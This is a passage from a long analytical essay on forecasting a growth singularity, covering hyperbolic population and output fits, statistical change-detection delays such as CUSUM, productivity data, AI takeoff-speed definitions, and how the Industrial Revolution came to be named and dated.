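Von Foerster and his co-authors had a curve and a loose argument about cooperation. In 1993 Kremer published a more exact mechanism, a feedback loop between population and technology. He tested it on the landmasses that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age: the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If larger populations produce more ideas, the larger landmasses should have developed faster, and by 1500 their ranking by technology did match their ranking by size. With only a handful of landmasses, other explanations are possible,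 but this evidence doesn't depend on fitting a curve.

Kremer then estimated b from population figures going back a million years. He compared the growth rate in each period with the population at its start, and got 1.22 for the data up to 1960. Any value above zero makes the equation reach infinity, but Kremer was trying to explain past growth, not predict a date.

In 2001 Johansen and Sornette fitted curves of this type to long series for world population, world output and stock markets, and arrived at a date of 2052, give or take ten years. They knew that population growth had peaked around 1970, and took this as the start of the change of regime they expect wherever a growth formula reaches infinity. They may be right, but this interpretation makes the theory hard to refute, since continued acceleration and a slowdown would both count in its favour.

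*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), by David Roodman, is the most careful attempt. Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His main series runs from 10,000 BC, when four million people lived on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in all, to 2019, when the total was $73.6 trillion.

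Earlier researchers had mostly treated history as a smooth curve plus errors, but Roodman used an equation in which random shocks occur at every moment and affect later growth. A plague, for example, affects growth in the next century because it leaves fewer people to have ideas. He used the equation to simulate thousands of alternative histories. In one of them the economy exploded before 3000 BC, while in others it had still not exploded by AD 5000. He had hoped that randomness would make infinity possible rather than inevitable, but starting from the economy of 2019 he put the probability of never reaching it at about 1 in 10⁶⁹. His estimate of b was 0.55, and the median date of the explosion was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of sixteen years either way.

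This range covers uncertainty within one model fitted to one series. Other reasonable choices of data moved the date much further:

| Fit | Data | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s | 2026 |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population, output and stock markets | 2052 |
| Roodman, preferred version | Output, 10,000 BC to 2019 | 2047 |
| Same model | Output from 1 million BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
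| Same model | Output from 1 million BC, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Same model | Output, 10,000 BC to 2000 | 2031 |
| Same model | As above, with another economist's estimates of early output | 2022 |
| Same model | Population, 10,000 BC to 2019 | 2175 |

When Roodman applied the model to output per person, the median simulated history reached infinity by 6600 BC.

The preferred series gives an explosion date of 2031 if the data stop in 2000 and 2047 if they stop in 2019. Adding nineteen years of data therefore delayed the predicted date by sixteen years. In both cases, the predicted date is about thirty years after the data end.

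The date moved because growth since 1960 has been slower than the model predicts. By the formula derived above, an economy with b at 0.55 and 28 years left in 2019 should have been growing at about 6.5 per cent a year. But world output had doubled since 2000, an average growth rate of 3.7 per cent a year. Starting the equation from that rate instead of the size of the economy, and ignoring random shocks, moves the predicted date of infinite output to the late 2060s. Roodman acknowledges the slowdown, and also found that nineteenth-century growth was faster than the model would have predicted from earlier history. Because both errors lasted for decades, they seem more likely to reflect the limits of a single equation than random shocks.

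### Whether history was hyperbolic at all

A date predicted from a hyperbola is credible only if growth followed a hyperbola for thousands of years. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, found very little evidence that it did. He reports that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel thinks a single transition from slow to fast growth explains the data at least as well as growth that had been accelerating since the first farmers.

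If one law produced the whole acceleration, people can extrapolate the growth curve to a date. But if farming and industry sped up growth for separate reasons, the next acceleration needs its own cause, and no one can predict from the curve whether or when that cause will arrive.

Small errors in the early population figures can determine whether growth appears to have accelerated early on. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, gave an example while debating the point with Garfinkel in the comments on his post. Suppose population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. At the same rate it would have grown about 13,000-fold in the ten thousand years before that, which is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have been slower then and accelerated later. But if the estimate for the year 1 is half the true figure, growth up to 1500 was perhaps only twofold. The same rate would then imply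 growth of about a hundredfold in the previous ten thousand years, which is much more plausible, and most of the evidence for an early acceleration disappears.

Christiano accepted that the ancient data were poor but still preferred continuous acceleration, because a hyperbola has fewer adjustable numbers than a series of separate exponentials and so is less likely to fit the data by luck. He also argued that it fits the period after 1500, for which the figures are better. Garfinkel replied that those figures are not very good either, because even in the 1970s estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 per cent. He added that one would expect a few centuries of acceleration during a single transition anyway.

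Garfinkel also estimated b from the population figures up to 1700. He got a range of about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, so these figures can't rule out plain exponential growth. He gave the result little weight because the data were unreliable, whichever conclusion they supported. Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly argued against a b of exactly 1, when any value above zero leads to infinity in finite time. He is right mathematically, and half of Garfinkel's range lies well above zero. But at the same growth rate, a b of 0.1 would put the date ten times as far away as a b of 1, so the exact value matters a great deal to anyone using the date.

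Roodman granted that growth may have accelerated in episodes but denied that this makes another acceleration unlikely. He pointed out that Hanson, who divided history into separate eras, expected an even faster era to follow. Garfinkel's criticism therefore weakens the case for any particular date more than the case for expecting another acceleration.

### A singularity cancelled around 1960

The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled*, accepted that growth had been hyperbolic but argued that this ended around 1960, when the time the world economy took to double stopped falling. Until then, the doubling times he plotted had fallen along a nearly straight line that pointed to a singularity in the early twenty-first century. He therefore thought that a Roman or medieval economist with modern methods would have predicted much the same date as a Victorian.

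Alexander attributes the change to a break in Kremer's loop. For most of history, people who had more food had more surviving children, and some of those children had new ideas. In the twentieth century, people who became richer began to have fewer children. The worldwide average fell from about five births per woman in the early 1950s to about two and a half in the late 2010s. Machines replaced some of the missing workers but, as Alexander puts it, "tractors can't invent things". The economy kept growing, but its growth rate stopped rising.

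A reader objected that the graph depended on an arbitrary starting year. Alexander had measured time backwards from 2020 on a logarithmic scale. When the reader measured it from 2050 or 2100 instead, the recent points moved close together and nearly fell on a straight line. This is a fair criticism of the graph, and Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" has a similar problem. Alexander answered with a version that had the size of the economy on the horizontal axis, which needs no starting year and shows the same break.

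According to the blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, the world economy doubled in the forty years to 1940, the twenty years to 1960 and the fifteen years to 1975. The next doubling took twenty years, and the one after that took longer. Somebody watching only the doublings could not have known that they had stopped getting shorter before 1990, when fifteen years had passed since 1975 without another doubling.

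Alexander's date of 1960 for the end of the trend is less secure than his main point. He writes that population left its hyperbolic path in 1961, but it grew faster than von Foerster's formula predicted until the mid-1970s, and the economy's fastest doubling ended in 1975. The end of the trend could reasonably be put anywhere between 1960 and 1975, so the choice of 1960 is partly a convention.

This cancelled singularity is also partly a case of late recognition. Demographers in the 1970s could see from census figures that the growth rate was falling, but they could not tell whether the fall would last. Roodman notes in his essay for Open Philanthropy that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation. When Alexander wrote, it was too early to tell whether the singularity had been cancelled or only postponed. He thought AI might repair the loop, because people could turn money into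 machines that do research, and the research would make more money. If that happened, historians might describe 1960 as the start of a pause.

### What infinity in a formula means

The formula must fail by the date at which it predicts infinity, and we can often show that it must fail much earlier. In von Foerster's formula, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years remaining. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America that rejected birth control, grew by about 4 per cent a year in the first half of the twentieth century, one of the fastest natural increases on record. The formula's growth rate reaches 4 per cent in 2002. Anyone who made this calculation in 1960 could have said, without knowing future birth rates, that the formula would fail at least 24 years before doomsday.

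We can't use the formula to predict what will happen when it fails. Roodman lists several things that his model leaves out. New inventions take time to spread, so real growth proceeds in steps and can't become infinite, though it could still become enormous. People adjust how much they save and invest as their circumstances change. Production also uses up energy and natural resources. When he added resources that the economy could deplete, his simulated explosion began as before and then turned into a collapse. World population growth slowed over several decades as parents had smaller families, with no explosion, collapse or other abrupt event.

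Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching infinity. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, describes a model in which human engineers improve AI at a constant percentage rate until it matches them, after which it improves itself. He measures AI by processor speed, which he assumes doubles every eighteen months, and supposes for illustration that people start a hundred times ahead. AI then catches up in about ten years. If its percentage growth rate is proportional to its ability after that, its ability becomes infinite in just over two more years. If the rate rises only with the logarithm of its ability, growth keeps accelerating, but its ability is finite at every date.

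Even if the curve does reach infinity, the date depends on b. From the same starting rate, it takes two years if b is 1, about 22 years if b is 0.1, and more than two centuries if b is 0.01.

Kendiukhov points out that current growth can't be used to determine which of these laws is right, because each can be fitted to the present exponential trend. They differ only in what happens once machines do the work. He does suggest a way to find out a little earlier. If AI begins to help with its own development before it equals its engineers, the growth rate should start to rise before the crossover, and a plot on a logarithmic scale should bend upwards from its straight line. Analysts would have to distinguish that bend from ordinary fluctuations while enough time remained for the finding to be useful.

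## How long economic data take to show a change of trend

Economic growth varies from year to year, so analysts can't immediately spot the bend that Kendiukhov describes. After a good year, they have to decide whether the trend has changed or the year was lucky. Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1920s, at first for factories, where inspectors need to detect that a machine has slipped out of adjustment before it spoils a whole batch. Their results give a rough idea of how long a faster trend could go unnoticed.

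### The CUSUM test

The standard method is the CUSUM test (short for "cumulative sum"), which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Suppose that an economy has grown by 3 per cent a year on average, that the yearly figures scatter around this trend with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and that an analyst is watching for a new trend of 6 per cent. Let μ be the old trend, δ the shift she is watching for and σ the standard deviation. If the figures follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, a year with growth x provides this much evidence for the new trend:

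z = (δ/σ²) · (x − μ − δ/2)

This is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable that figure is under the new trend than under the old one. Here it equals 0.75 × (x − 4.5), where x is growth in per cent, so growth above 4.5 per cent, halfway between the two trends, is evidence for the new trend, and growth below it is evidence against.

Each year the analyst adds z to a running total. If the total falls below zero, she sets it back to zero. When it reaches a threshold, in this case 4.6, she announces a change. In the table, the trend rises to 6 per cent at the start of year 4:

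| Year | Growth | Evidence (z) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | −1.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3% | −1.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 7% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 4% | −0.4 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 8% | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 7 | 6% | 1.1 | 5.3 (alarm) |

The analyst raises the alarm after four years of the new trend. Without the reset to zero, decades of ordinary growth would have built up a large negative total that the new trend would have had to cancel first. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) explains that the evidence must be negative on average before a change, so that the total keeps returning to zero. The average time between false alarms then grows exponentially with the threshold.

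### How the wait depends on the size of the shift

Once the trend has shifted, average growth is μ + δ, so the running total rises by an average of

D = δ²/(2σ²)

each year. Let γ (gamma) be the average number of years between false alarms when nothing has changed. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Multi-Stream Non-Stationary Processes* (2024) gives ln(γ) as the standard choice of threshold. Since the total has to climb to ln(γ) at a rate of D a year,

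delay ≈ ln(γ)/D

The American statistician Gary Lorden judged tests by their average delay in the worst case. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, gives this formula for the shortest such delay that a test can achieve. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives it as a lower limit for every test when false alarms are rare. A different test of the same data therefore could not shorten the wait by much.

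If σ is 2 points and the analyst accepts one false alarm a century, ln(γ) is 4.6 and the waits are as follows:

| Rise in the trend | D | Wait by the formula | Wait with an adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.125 | 37 years | 15 years |
| 2 points | 0.5 | 9 years | 6 years |
| 3 points | 1.125 | 4 years | 3 years |
| 8 points | 8 | First annual figure | First annual figure |

The last column is there because the formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare. With the threshold at 4.6, a test for a 1-point rise would give a false alarm only about once in 1,400 years. If the analyst lowers the threshold until false alarms come once a century, she waits about 15 years instead of 37.

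In either column, the wait depends far more on the size of the shift than on anything else. By the formula, halving the shift quadruples the wait, whereas accepting only one false alarm in a thousand years makes it only 50% longer. Growth 8 points above the old trend is four standard deviations above it, which chance alone would produce about once in 30,000 years. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives a simulated example in which a lower threshold would have caught the change sooner but would also have set off a false alarm at the 112th observation.

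People are therefore likely to recognise a modest acceleration late and an explosive one almost immediately. If machines made the economy double every month, as Hanson thought possible, one month's figures would be enough to show the change. Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate keeps rising, so evidence of the change accumulates faster every year.

Modest shifts probably take longer to detect than the table suggests. The formula assumes that the analyst knows the old trend and the usual scatter around it, and that one year's deviation from the trend is unrelated to the next year's. But in real economies, good years cluster in booms. The change must also show up in the statistics before anyone can detect it there.

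### American productivity since 1973

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by nearly 3 per cent a year in the United States until 1973, by about 1.5 per cent until the mid-1990s, and then by nearly 3 per cent again. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, note that the standard deviation of yearly growth was about equal to each of these shifts. This makes D one half, so the wait is nine years by the formula and six with the adjusted threshold.

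To find out how long economists actually took to recognise the slowdown, Edge and her co-authors collected the trend growth estimates that official bodies and forecasters had published at the time. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, put the trend at 2.8 per cent in early 1970, then lowered its estimate to 2.4 per cent in 1974, 2.1 per cent in 1977 and 1.5 per cent in 1979. Academic economists did not begin to agree that growth had slowed until the late 1970s.

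The speed-up of the 1990s took about as long to recognise. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the trend at 1.3 per cent in 1995, 1.2 per cent in 1997 and 1.8 per cent in 1999, then raised it to 2.3 per cent in 2000 and 2.7 per cent in 2001. In 1997 Alan Blinder, a recent vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, put the trend at 1.1 per cent, the average of the previous 23 years.

Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule, known as a Kalman filter, came very close to these estimates. Each year the forecaster moves her estimate of the trend 11.5 per cent of the way towards the latest growth figure. After the trend shifts, her estimate gets halfway to the new value in about six years. If she moved it 22 per cent of the way each year, it would get halfway in about three, but her estimates would fluctuate more than those of real forecasters did.

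Inaccurate early data caused part of the delay in the 1990s. In January 1997 the official figures showed that productivity had grown by 0.7 per cent in 1996. By January 1999 statisticians had revised this to 2.5 per cent. Economists who saw no acceleration in 1997 had read the published figures correctly. But better data alone would not have eliminated the delay. When Edge and her co-authors applied the rule to the data as revised by 2004, its estimate of trend growth rose only from 1.7 per cent in 1995 to 1.9 per cent in 2000.

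A forecaster can also shorten the wait by looking at more than one series. In *Tracking the New Economy* (2003, published in a journal in 2007), Kahn and Rich combined productivity with pay and consumer spending, both measured per hour of work. All three should grow at the same rate in the long run, but their short-term fluctuations differ, so a change that appears in all of them is less likely to be chance. Their model assumes that the economy is always in either a high-growth or a low-growth regime, and it calculates the probability of each. Using only the data available at the time, it would have shown a clear rise in the probability of high growth by 1998 and near certainty by 1999. Kahn and Rich count this as detection within two years because they date the shift to 1997, but it would be four years if the shift took place in 1995.

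Kahn and Rich built their model knowing what had happened in the 1990s, so the next shift was a fairer test of it. In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (November 2006), they called a warning of slower growth in the third quarter of 2005 a "false alarm" and put the probability of being in the low-growth regime below 5 per cent. But in *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* (2011), they concluded that the slowdown had begun in 2004. The warning was right, though perhaps by luck, because it came from weak pay figures that statisticians later revised upwards.

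In August 2007 the model first assigned a high probability to the slowdown, mainly because new revisions had lowered the growth of the previous three years. Productivity jumped by more than 6 per cent in 2009, and by June 2011 the probability of low growth had fallen to about 40 per cent. Two months later another set of revisions raised it to 90 per cent. Economists who relied on the model had to wait three years for a first confirmation of the slowdown and seven years for a lasting one.

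Economists may again be waiting for data to show whether productivity growth has shifted. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) used the same model and put the probability of a high-growth regime at 41 per cent. A few months earlier the model had still pointed to low growth, and most of the change came from a revision of data going back to 2018. In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that productivity had risen by about 2.7 per cent in 2025 and that the United States was entering a "harvest phase", though he wanted several more periods of strong growth before calling it a long-term trend. *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (Abdelrahman and Foerster, 2026) found no strong evidence of a shift in two well-known measures, but noted that the signals had been just as mixed early in the 1990s surge.

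According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), US labour productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, against 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle. The rise is 0.7 percentage points, while yearly growth usually varies by about 1.5 points. A test set to give one false alarm a century would need about 42 years to confirm such a rise by the formula, or 16 with the adjusted threshold, and fewer than seven years have passed since the end of 2019.

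### The dating of recessions

Americans also learn the official dates of their recessions late. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, has chosen these dates since 1978. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, the committee has taken between four and twelve months to announce that a recession had started, and between eight and twenty-one to announce that one had ended. In April 1991 it announced that a recession had begun in July 1990. It later decided that this recession had ended in March 1991, the month before the announcement. It announced the end of the 1980 recession in July 1981, and later dated the start of the next recession to that same month.

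Slow data are only part of the reason for the delay. The committee defines a peak as the month in which activity is highest before a significant decline, so nobody can identify the peak until the decline has taken place. The committee also waits until it has no doubt and statisticians have made their usual revisions. This is like setting a very high threshold in a CUSUM test. The committee has never had to change a date it announced, but its caution makes the delays longer.

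The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates US recessions, made its fastest announcement in 2020. It took four months to identify February as the peak, just before the pandemic closed much of the economy. People could see the downturn sooner, because new claims for unemployment insurance, which the government publishes weekly, reached unprecedented levels in the second half of March. An official announcement may therefore come long after most people have noticed an economic event, especially a large one.

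### How output statistics can miss a change

Statisticians measure output by adding up what people spend and adjusting for changes in prices. If this year's telephone costs the same as last year's but takes better photographs, they have to estimate how much the improvement is worth. Free services, such as online maps, hardly enter the total. The Cleveland Fed economists cite research suggesting that this problem is especially severe in services that depend on information technology, such as banking.

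Investment in a new technology may even make productivity appear to fall. Suppose a company with a hundred employees takes ten off their usual work to reorganise the business around a new computer system. Their hours count as labour, but the better organisation they create does not count as output, so measured productivity drops by about a tenth. It rises above its old level only when the system starts to raise output. Brynjolfsson and two co-authors called this pattern the productivity J-curve. The information-technology revolution began in the 1970s, but in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains appeared only after more than twenty years of slow productivity growth.

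Undercounting does not necessarily hide a change of trend. If statisticians miss half a percentage point of growth every year, they still measure the size of the shift correctly. The Cleveland Fed economists make this argument, but add that their model may have missed a return to faster growth if the undercount has increased since 2005.

Even very rapid progress could have only a small effect on output if it were confined to some products. For example, people might spend half their money on things AI can make and half on things it can't, and always want the two in the same proportions. If the first half became ten times cheaper, they could afford about 1.8 times as much of everything. If it became ten thousand times cheaper, they could afford just under twice as much, because the prices of the other half wouldn't have fallen. Total output would be nearly the same in both cases, so it would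 be hard to tell them apart from that figure alone.

The figures can also appear to show a change that has not happened. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points out that output per hour rises when companies shed workers they had kept on through a downturn, even without new technology.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) uses "singularity" for a boundary in the progress of computing and AI beyond which economic growth would accelerate sharply. Its key question is how easily people can use a few fast-improving products in place of everything else, because that determines whether those products can speed up the whole economy.

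The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, the input that improves slowly limits overall growth. If it is above 1, producers shift towards the input that improves quickly, and growth accelerates.

*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, describes one of Nordhaus's simulations. The amount of labour stays constant, technology makes capital 10 per cent more effective every year, and the elasticity between labour and information capital is 1.25. Growth speeds up even though the rate of innovation never changes, because capital accounts for an increasing share of production.

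The acceleration is very slow. In standard models of this kind, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is proportional to effective capital per worker raised to the power (e − 1)/e, where e is the elasticity. When e is 1.25, the exponent is one fifth. For capital's share of income to rise from a third to nine tenths, the ratio has to grow eighteenfold, which requires effective capital per worker to grow by a factor of 18⁵, or about 1.9 million. At 10 per cent a year, that takes about 150 years. It would take less time in practice, because people would also invest in more capital, but economists would still have decades to see such a singularity coming.

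Nordhaus therefore looked for early signs of it, mainly in American data. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises his six tests:

| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | Fails |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It was rising slowly | Passes |
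| Capital goods become much cheaper | Apart from computers, their prices were falling only slowly | Fails |
| The stock of capital grows faster than output | It was growing more slowly | Fails |
| Information makes up more and more of the capital stock | Its share was rising slowly | Passes |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing | Fails |

Wages are on the list because labour is the scarce input in Nordhaus's model, and each worker has more and more capital to work with. Even the two tests that pass did not suggest that a singularity would come soon. According to the forum post, Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, meaning not before 2100. The journal version, Nordhaus (2021), appeared before the current generation of AI systems.

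Some American figures have since moved towards what he would expect before a singularity. The Tribune reports that labour's share of output in the business sector fell to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, so capital's share has presumably grown. Productivity growth has picked up, though not by enough to establish a new trend. Hourly pay rose by only 1.0 per cent in a year after inflation, which is no sign of the wage boom his model predicts.

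These tests are good evidence against a singularity of the kind Nordhaus modelled, which builds up for decades across the whole economy. They are much weaker evidence against a hard takeoff of the kind Vinge imagined, because an economy could fail all six tests the week before it began.

### When a slow takeoff could be declared

Economists can also use output to judge how abruptly AI transforms the world. In a definition quoted by the research group AI Impacts, Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output that doubles in four years grows by an average of 19 per cent a year, several times its present rate, so even in a "slow" takeoff world output would grow faster than ever before. Bostrom reserved "slow" for takeoffs that last decades or centuries.

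People can agree on the criterion beforehand and check it against published figures, but only after a delay. If growth had jumped to 19 per cent on 1 January 2027, the four years would end on 31 December 2030, and nobody could confirm the doubling until the statistics came out in 2031. It would then be clear that no one-year doubling had come first, but not whether one would ever follow. Without one, the world would have had a few years of remarkable growth but perhaps no takeoff.

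The CUSUM test would react sooner. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* contains a simple model in which AI can replace people completely, so that world output is what people produce plus what AI produces. The table assumes that AI's output triples every year, that people's output grows by 3 per cent a year, and that each produces 100 units in year 4:

| Year | AI's output | World output | Growth of world output |
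|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90 | |
| 1 | 4 | 95 | 6% |
| 2 | 11 | 105 | 11% |
| 3 | 33 | 130 | 24% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 5 | 300 | 403 | 102% |

World output more than doubles between year 0 and year 4 and doubles again in year 5 alone, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. An analyst running the test described above, with an old trend of 3 per cent and a standard deviation of 2 points, would detect a change of trend from the figures for year 2. That is two years before the four-year doubling is complete and three years before the one-year doubling is complete.

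*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* objects that gradual progress in AI could fail the criterion, and the same model shows how. AI might improve steadily for years but have little effect on the economy until it was almost able to transform it. If AI's output grew tenfold every year instead of threefold, the first one-year doubling of world output would begin when AI produced only about an eighth as much as people. In the four years before that, world output would have risen by only about a quarter. Christiano's definition would classify this as a fast takeoff, even though AI had been growing at the same rate all along. World output would have grown by about 14 per cent in the last year before the doubling, enough to set off the alarm, but statisticians would publish that figure when the doubling was already under way.

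AI Impacts also looked for past cases when output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. Likely cases include the period between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, when farming spread. Garfinkel considered the figures for that period close to guesswork, so they can hardly show how abrupt the change was.

Analysts can also use measurements of what AI systems can do, which may show a break in the trend before economic output does. They may need these measurements if the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo is right that people could lose their last chance to change course before output accelerates.

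## How the Industrial Revolution was named and dated

Better statistics could shorten the delays in recognising a change of trend, but people would still have to wait before they could make some statements about their own time. The American philosopher Arthur Danto argued this in 1962 and again in a 1965 book. He imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens, even in other people's minds, and writes it all down at once. Even the Chronicler could not have written in Prague in May 1618 that the Thirty Years' War had begun.

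### Danto's narrative sentences

Danto used the term "narrative sentence" for a sentence that describes an event by referring to later ones. Historians need such sentences all the time, so even a perfect record made in 1618 would be inadequate as history. *What did Danto show?*, a philosophical paper about his argument, repeats another of his examples, in which the Chronicler could record Isaac Newton's birth only as the birth of one more baby. The paper also gives an example from biology, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. When a group of animals splits off from a population, nobody can tell whether a new species has begun until many generations have passed.

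"The singularity began in 2031" would be a narrative sentence if "singularity" meant a whole transformation, because it would be true only if the rest of the transformation followed. "World output grew by 20 per cent in 2031" refers to nothing after that year, so the Chronicler could write it as soon as the year ended.

According to *What did Danto show?*, somebody with full information might still miss an event's importance because the future is undecided, as in Prague, or because people lack the necessary concept. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours examining the rocks of a Welsh valley for fossils. Neither noticed the scored rocks and perched boulders that a glacier had left all around them. Darwin later wrote that a house destroyed by fire did not tell its story more plainly than the valley did. Nothing about that glacier depended on the future, so he could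 have recognised its traces in 1831 if he had known what to look for.

The paper accepts Danto's argument but considers it unimportant in practice, because everybody already knows that an explanation can't be confirmed while the outcome is undecided. A witness can still measure what is happening and forecast what will follow. A midwife who examines a pregnant woman in March can't know that a child will be born in September, but she can give a due date that helps the parents prepare. Her forecast is good because midwives have seen many pregnancies. Nobody has seen a singularity, so forecasters have to rely on theory or on the nearest precedent. The Industrial Revolution is an obvious candidate, and able people tried to forecast what would follow it while it was still going on.

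### What contemporaries expected and what they noticed

None of the three most famous economists of the period expected living standards to keep rising for two centuries. In 1776 Adam Smith wrote that a country could acquire only as much wealth as its soil, climate and position allowed, after which wages and profits would be low. He thought perhaps no country had yet reached that limit, though China had stopped growing long before.

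Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while the food supply can at best grow by a fixed amount in that time. He started with 7 million people in Britain and enough food for all of them, and calculated that a century later there would be 112 million people and food for 35 million. Britain had about 37 million people in 1901, but they ate better than their ancestors had in 1798, partly because they imported much of their food.

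David Ricardo, writing in 1817, expected a growing population to farm poorer and poorer land. Food would take more labour to produce, landlords would collect higher rents, and profits would fall until nobody had a reason to invest. He knew that better machines and farming methods could interrupt this decline, but he did not expect them to prevent it indefinitely. The historian E. A. Wrigley has argued that such pessimism was reasonable in an economy that got nearly all its food, fibre and fuel from the land. Coal removed much of the limit that land set on growth, since it supplied energy without taking up fields.

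Economists also had very little data. Britain held its first census in 1801. Twenty years earlier, the writer Richard Price had argued that England's population was shrinking, when it was growing quickly.

Even perfect figures would have shown Smith almost no growth in productivity when he published in 1776. Modern estimates compiled in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) show no growth in British output per hour worked between 1760 and 1780. Ricardo had slightly more growth to observe, as *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) reports that output per worker rose by 15.9 per cent between 1770 and 1820, or about 0.3 per cent a year.

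A contemporary with good figures might have learned more by comparing wages with population. Population growth rose from about 0.36 per cent a year before 1770 to 1.13 per cent in the following fifty years. In earlier centuries, the economy could support population growth of just under 0.5 per cent a year before wages began to fall. Crafts calculates that, if this relationship had held, the faster growth would have reduced real wages by about a quarter by 1820. Instead, earnings rose by 11.6 per cent. Nobody could have seen how striking this was without knowing how population growth had affected wages in the past.

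People whose trades were changing noticed much sooner. In 1779 crowds in Lancashire destroyed one of the spinning mills of Richard Arkwright, the inventor of the water frame. From 1811 the Luddites smashed knitting frames in the Midlands, and later other machines further north. The government sent some 12,000 soldiers, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. These workers could see that machines were harming their livelihoods, but they had no way of knowing how industry would benefit their great-grandchildren.

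In *Signs of the Times* (1829), the essayist Thomas Carlyle saw a more general change and called his era the "Age of Machinery". He described machines driving craftsmen out of their workshops, wealth collecting in fewer hands, and people becoming mechanical in their thoughts and feelings as well as in their work. An observer could therefore recognise a transformation of society while it was happening, without national statistics. But Carlyle was describing the present, and he left the effects of the new wealth on society to the economists, who forecast the long run but underestimated it.

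### How the revolution got its name

French writers had been using the phrase "industrial revolution" since around 1800. In 1837 the economist Adolphe Blanqui applied it to what had happened in Britain since the inventions of Arkwright and James Watt, and compared this with the political revolution in France. Friedrich Engels used it in his 1845 book on the English working class, remarking that people were only then beginning to recognise the event's historical importance. His book did not appear in English until 1887. The phrase became common in Britain through the lectures of the Oxford historian Arnold Toynbee, published in 1884, the year after he died.

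Arkwright and Watt both patented their most famous inventions in 1769. Blanqui wrote 68 years after those patents, and Toynbee's lectures appeared 115 years after them. If the Industrial Revolution lasted from the 1760s to the 1830s, as Crafts says people usually assume, Blanqui was writing at about the time it ended, and Toynbee's lectures reached British readers about half a century later.

The Industrial Revolution took longer to name than the Thirty Years' War, which people were already calling by that name when it ended in 1648. A peace treaty marked the end of the war, so they only had to count the years. The Industrial Revolution had no definite end date, and before anyone could name it, people had to decide that spinning machines, steam engines, ironworks and growing towns were all parts of one change.

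The choice of concept also affects the date. Toynbee began his account in 1760, but he thought the essence of the change was competition replacing medieval regulations on production and trade. Someone who accepted this definition would look for the starting date in law books, while an economist would look at output.

### How new data moved the date

For a long time historians dated the start of the Industrial Revolution largely by inventions, because they had no reliable figures for national output. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates that became the standard ones for a generation. In *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959*, a review essay on their book, Harley explains that traditional accounts had put the beginning of faster growth in the 1760s and 1770s. Deane and Cole found one acceleration in the 1740s and a sharper one in the 1780s and 1790s, with no break in the decades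 between.

Both accelerations in Deane and Cole's index may have come from the way they built it. Nobody had recorded the output of eighteenth-century farms or services, which made up nearly three quarters of the index in 1700, so they assumed that it mostly rose in line with population. For the manufactures that Britain traded abroad, they used the official values of imports and exports. Harley points out that the index accelerates in the 1740s because population does, and in the 1780s because foreign trade does. When Deane and Cole then explained growth by population and trade, their argument was close to circular. Other figures in the same book were inconsistent with the index. Textiles were supposed to be the most dynamic industry, but these figures showed textile output rising by only a third between 1770 and 1800, while manufacturing as a whole more than doubled in the index.

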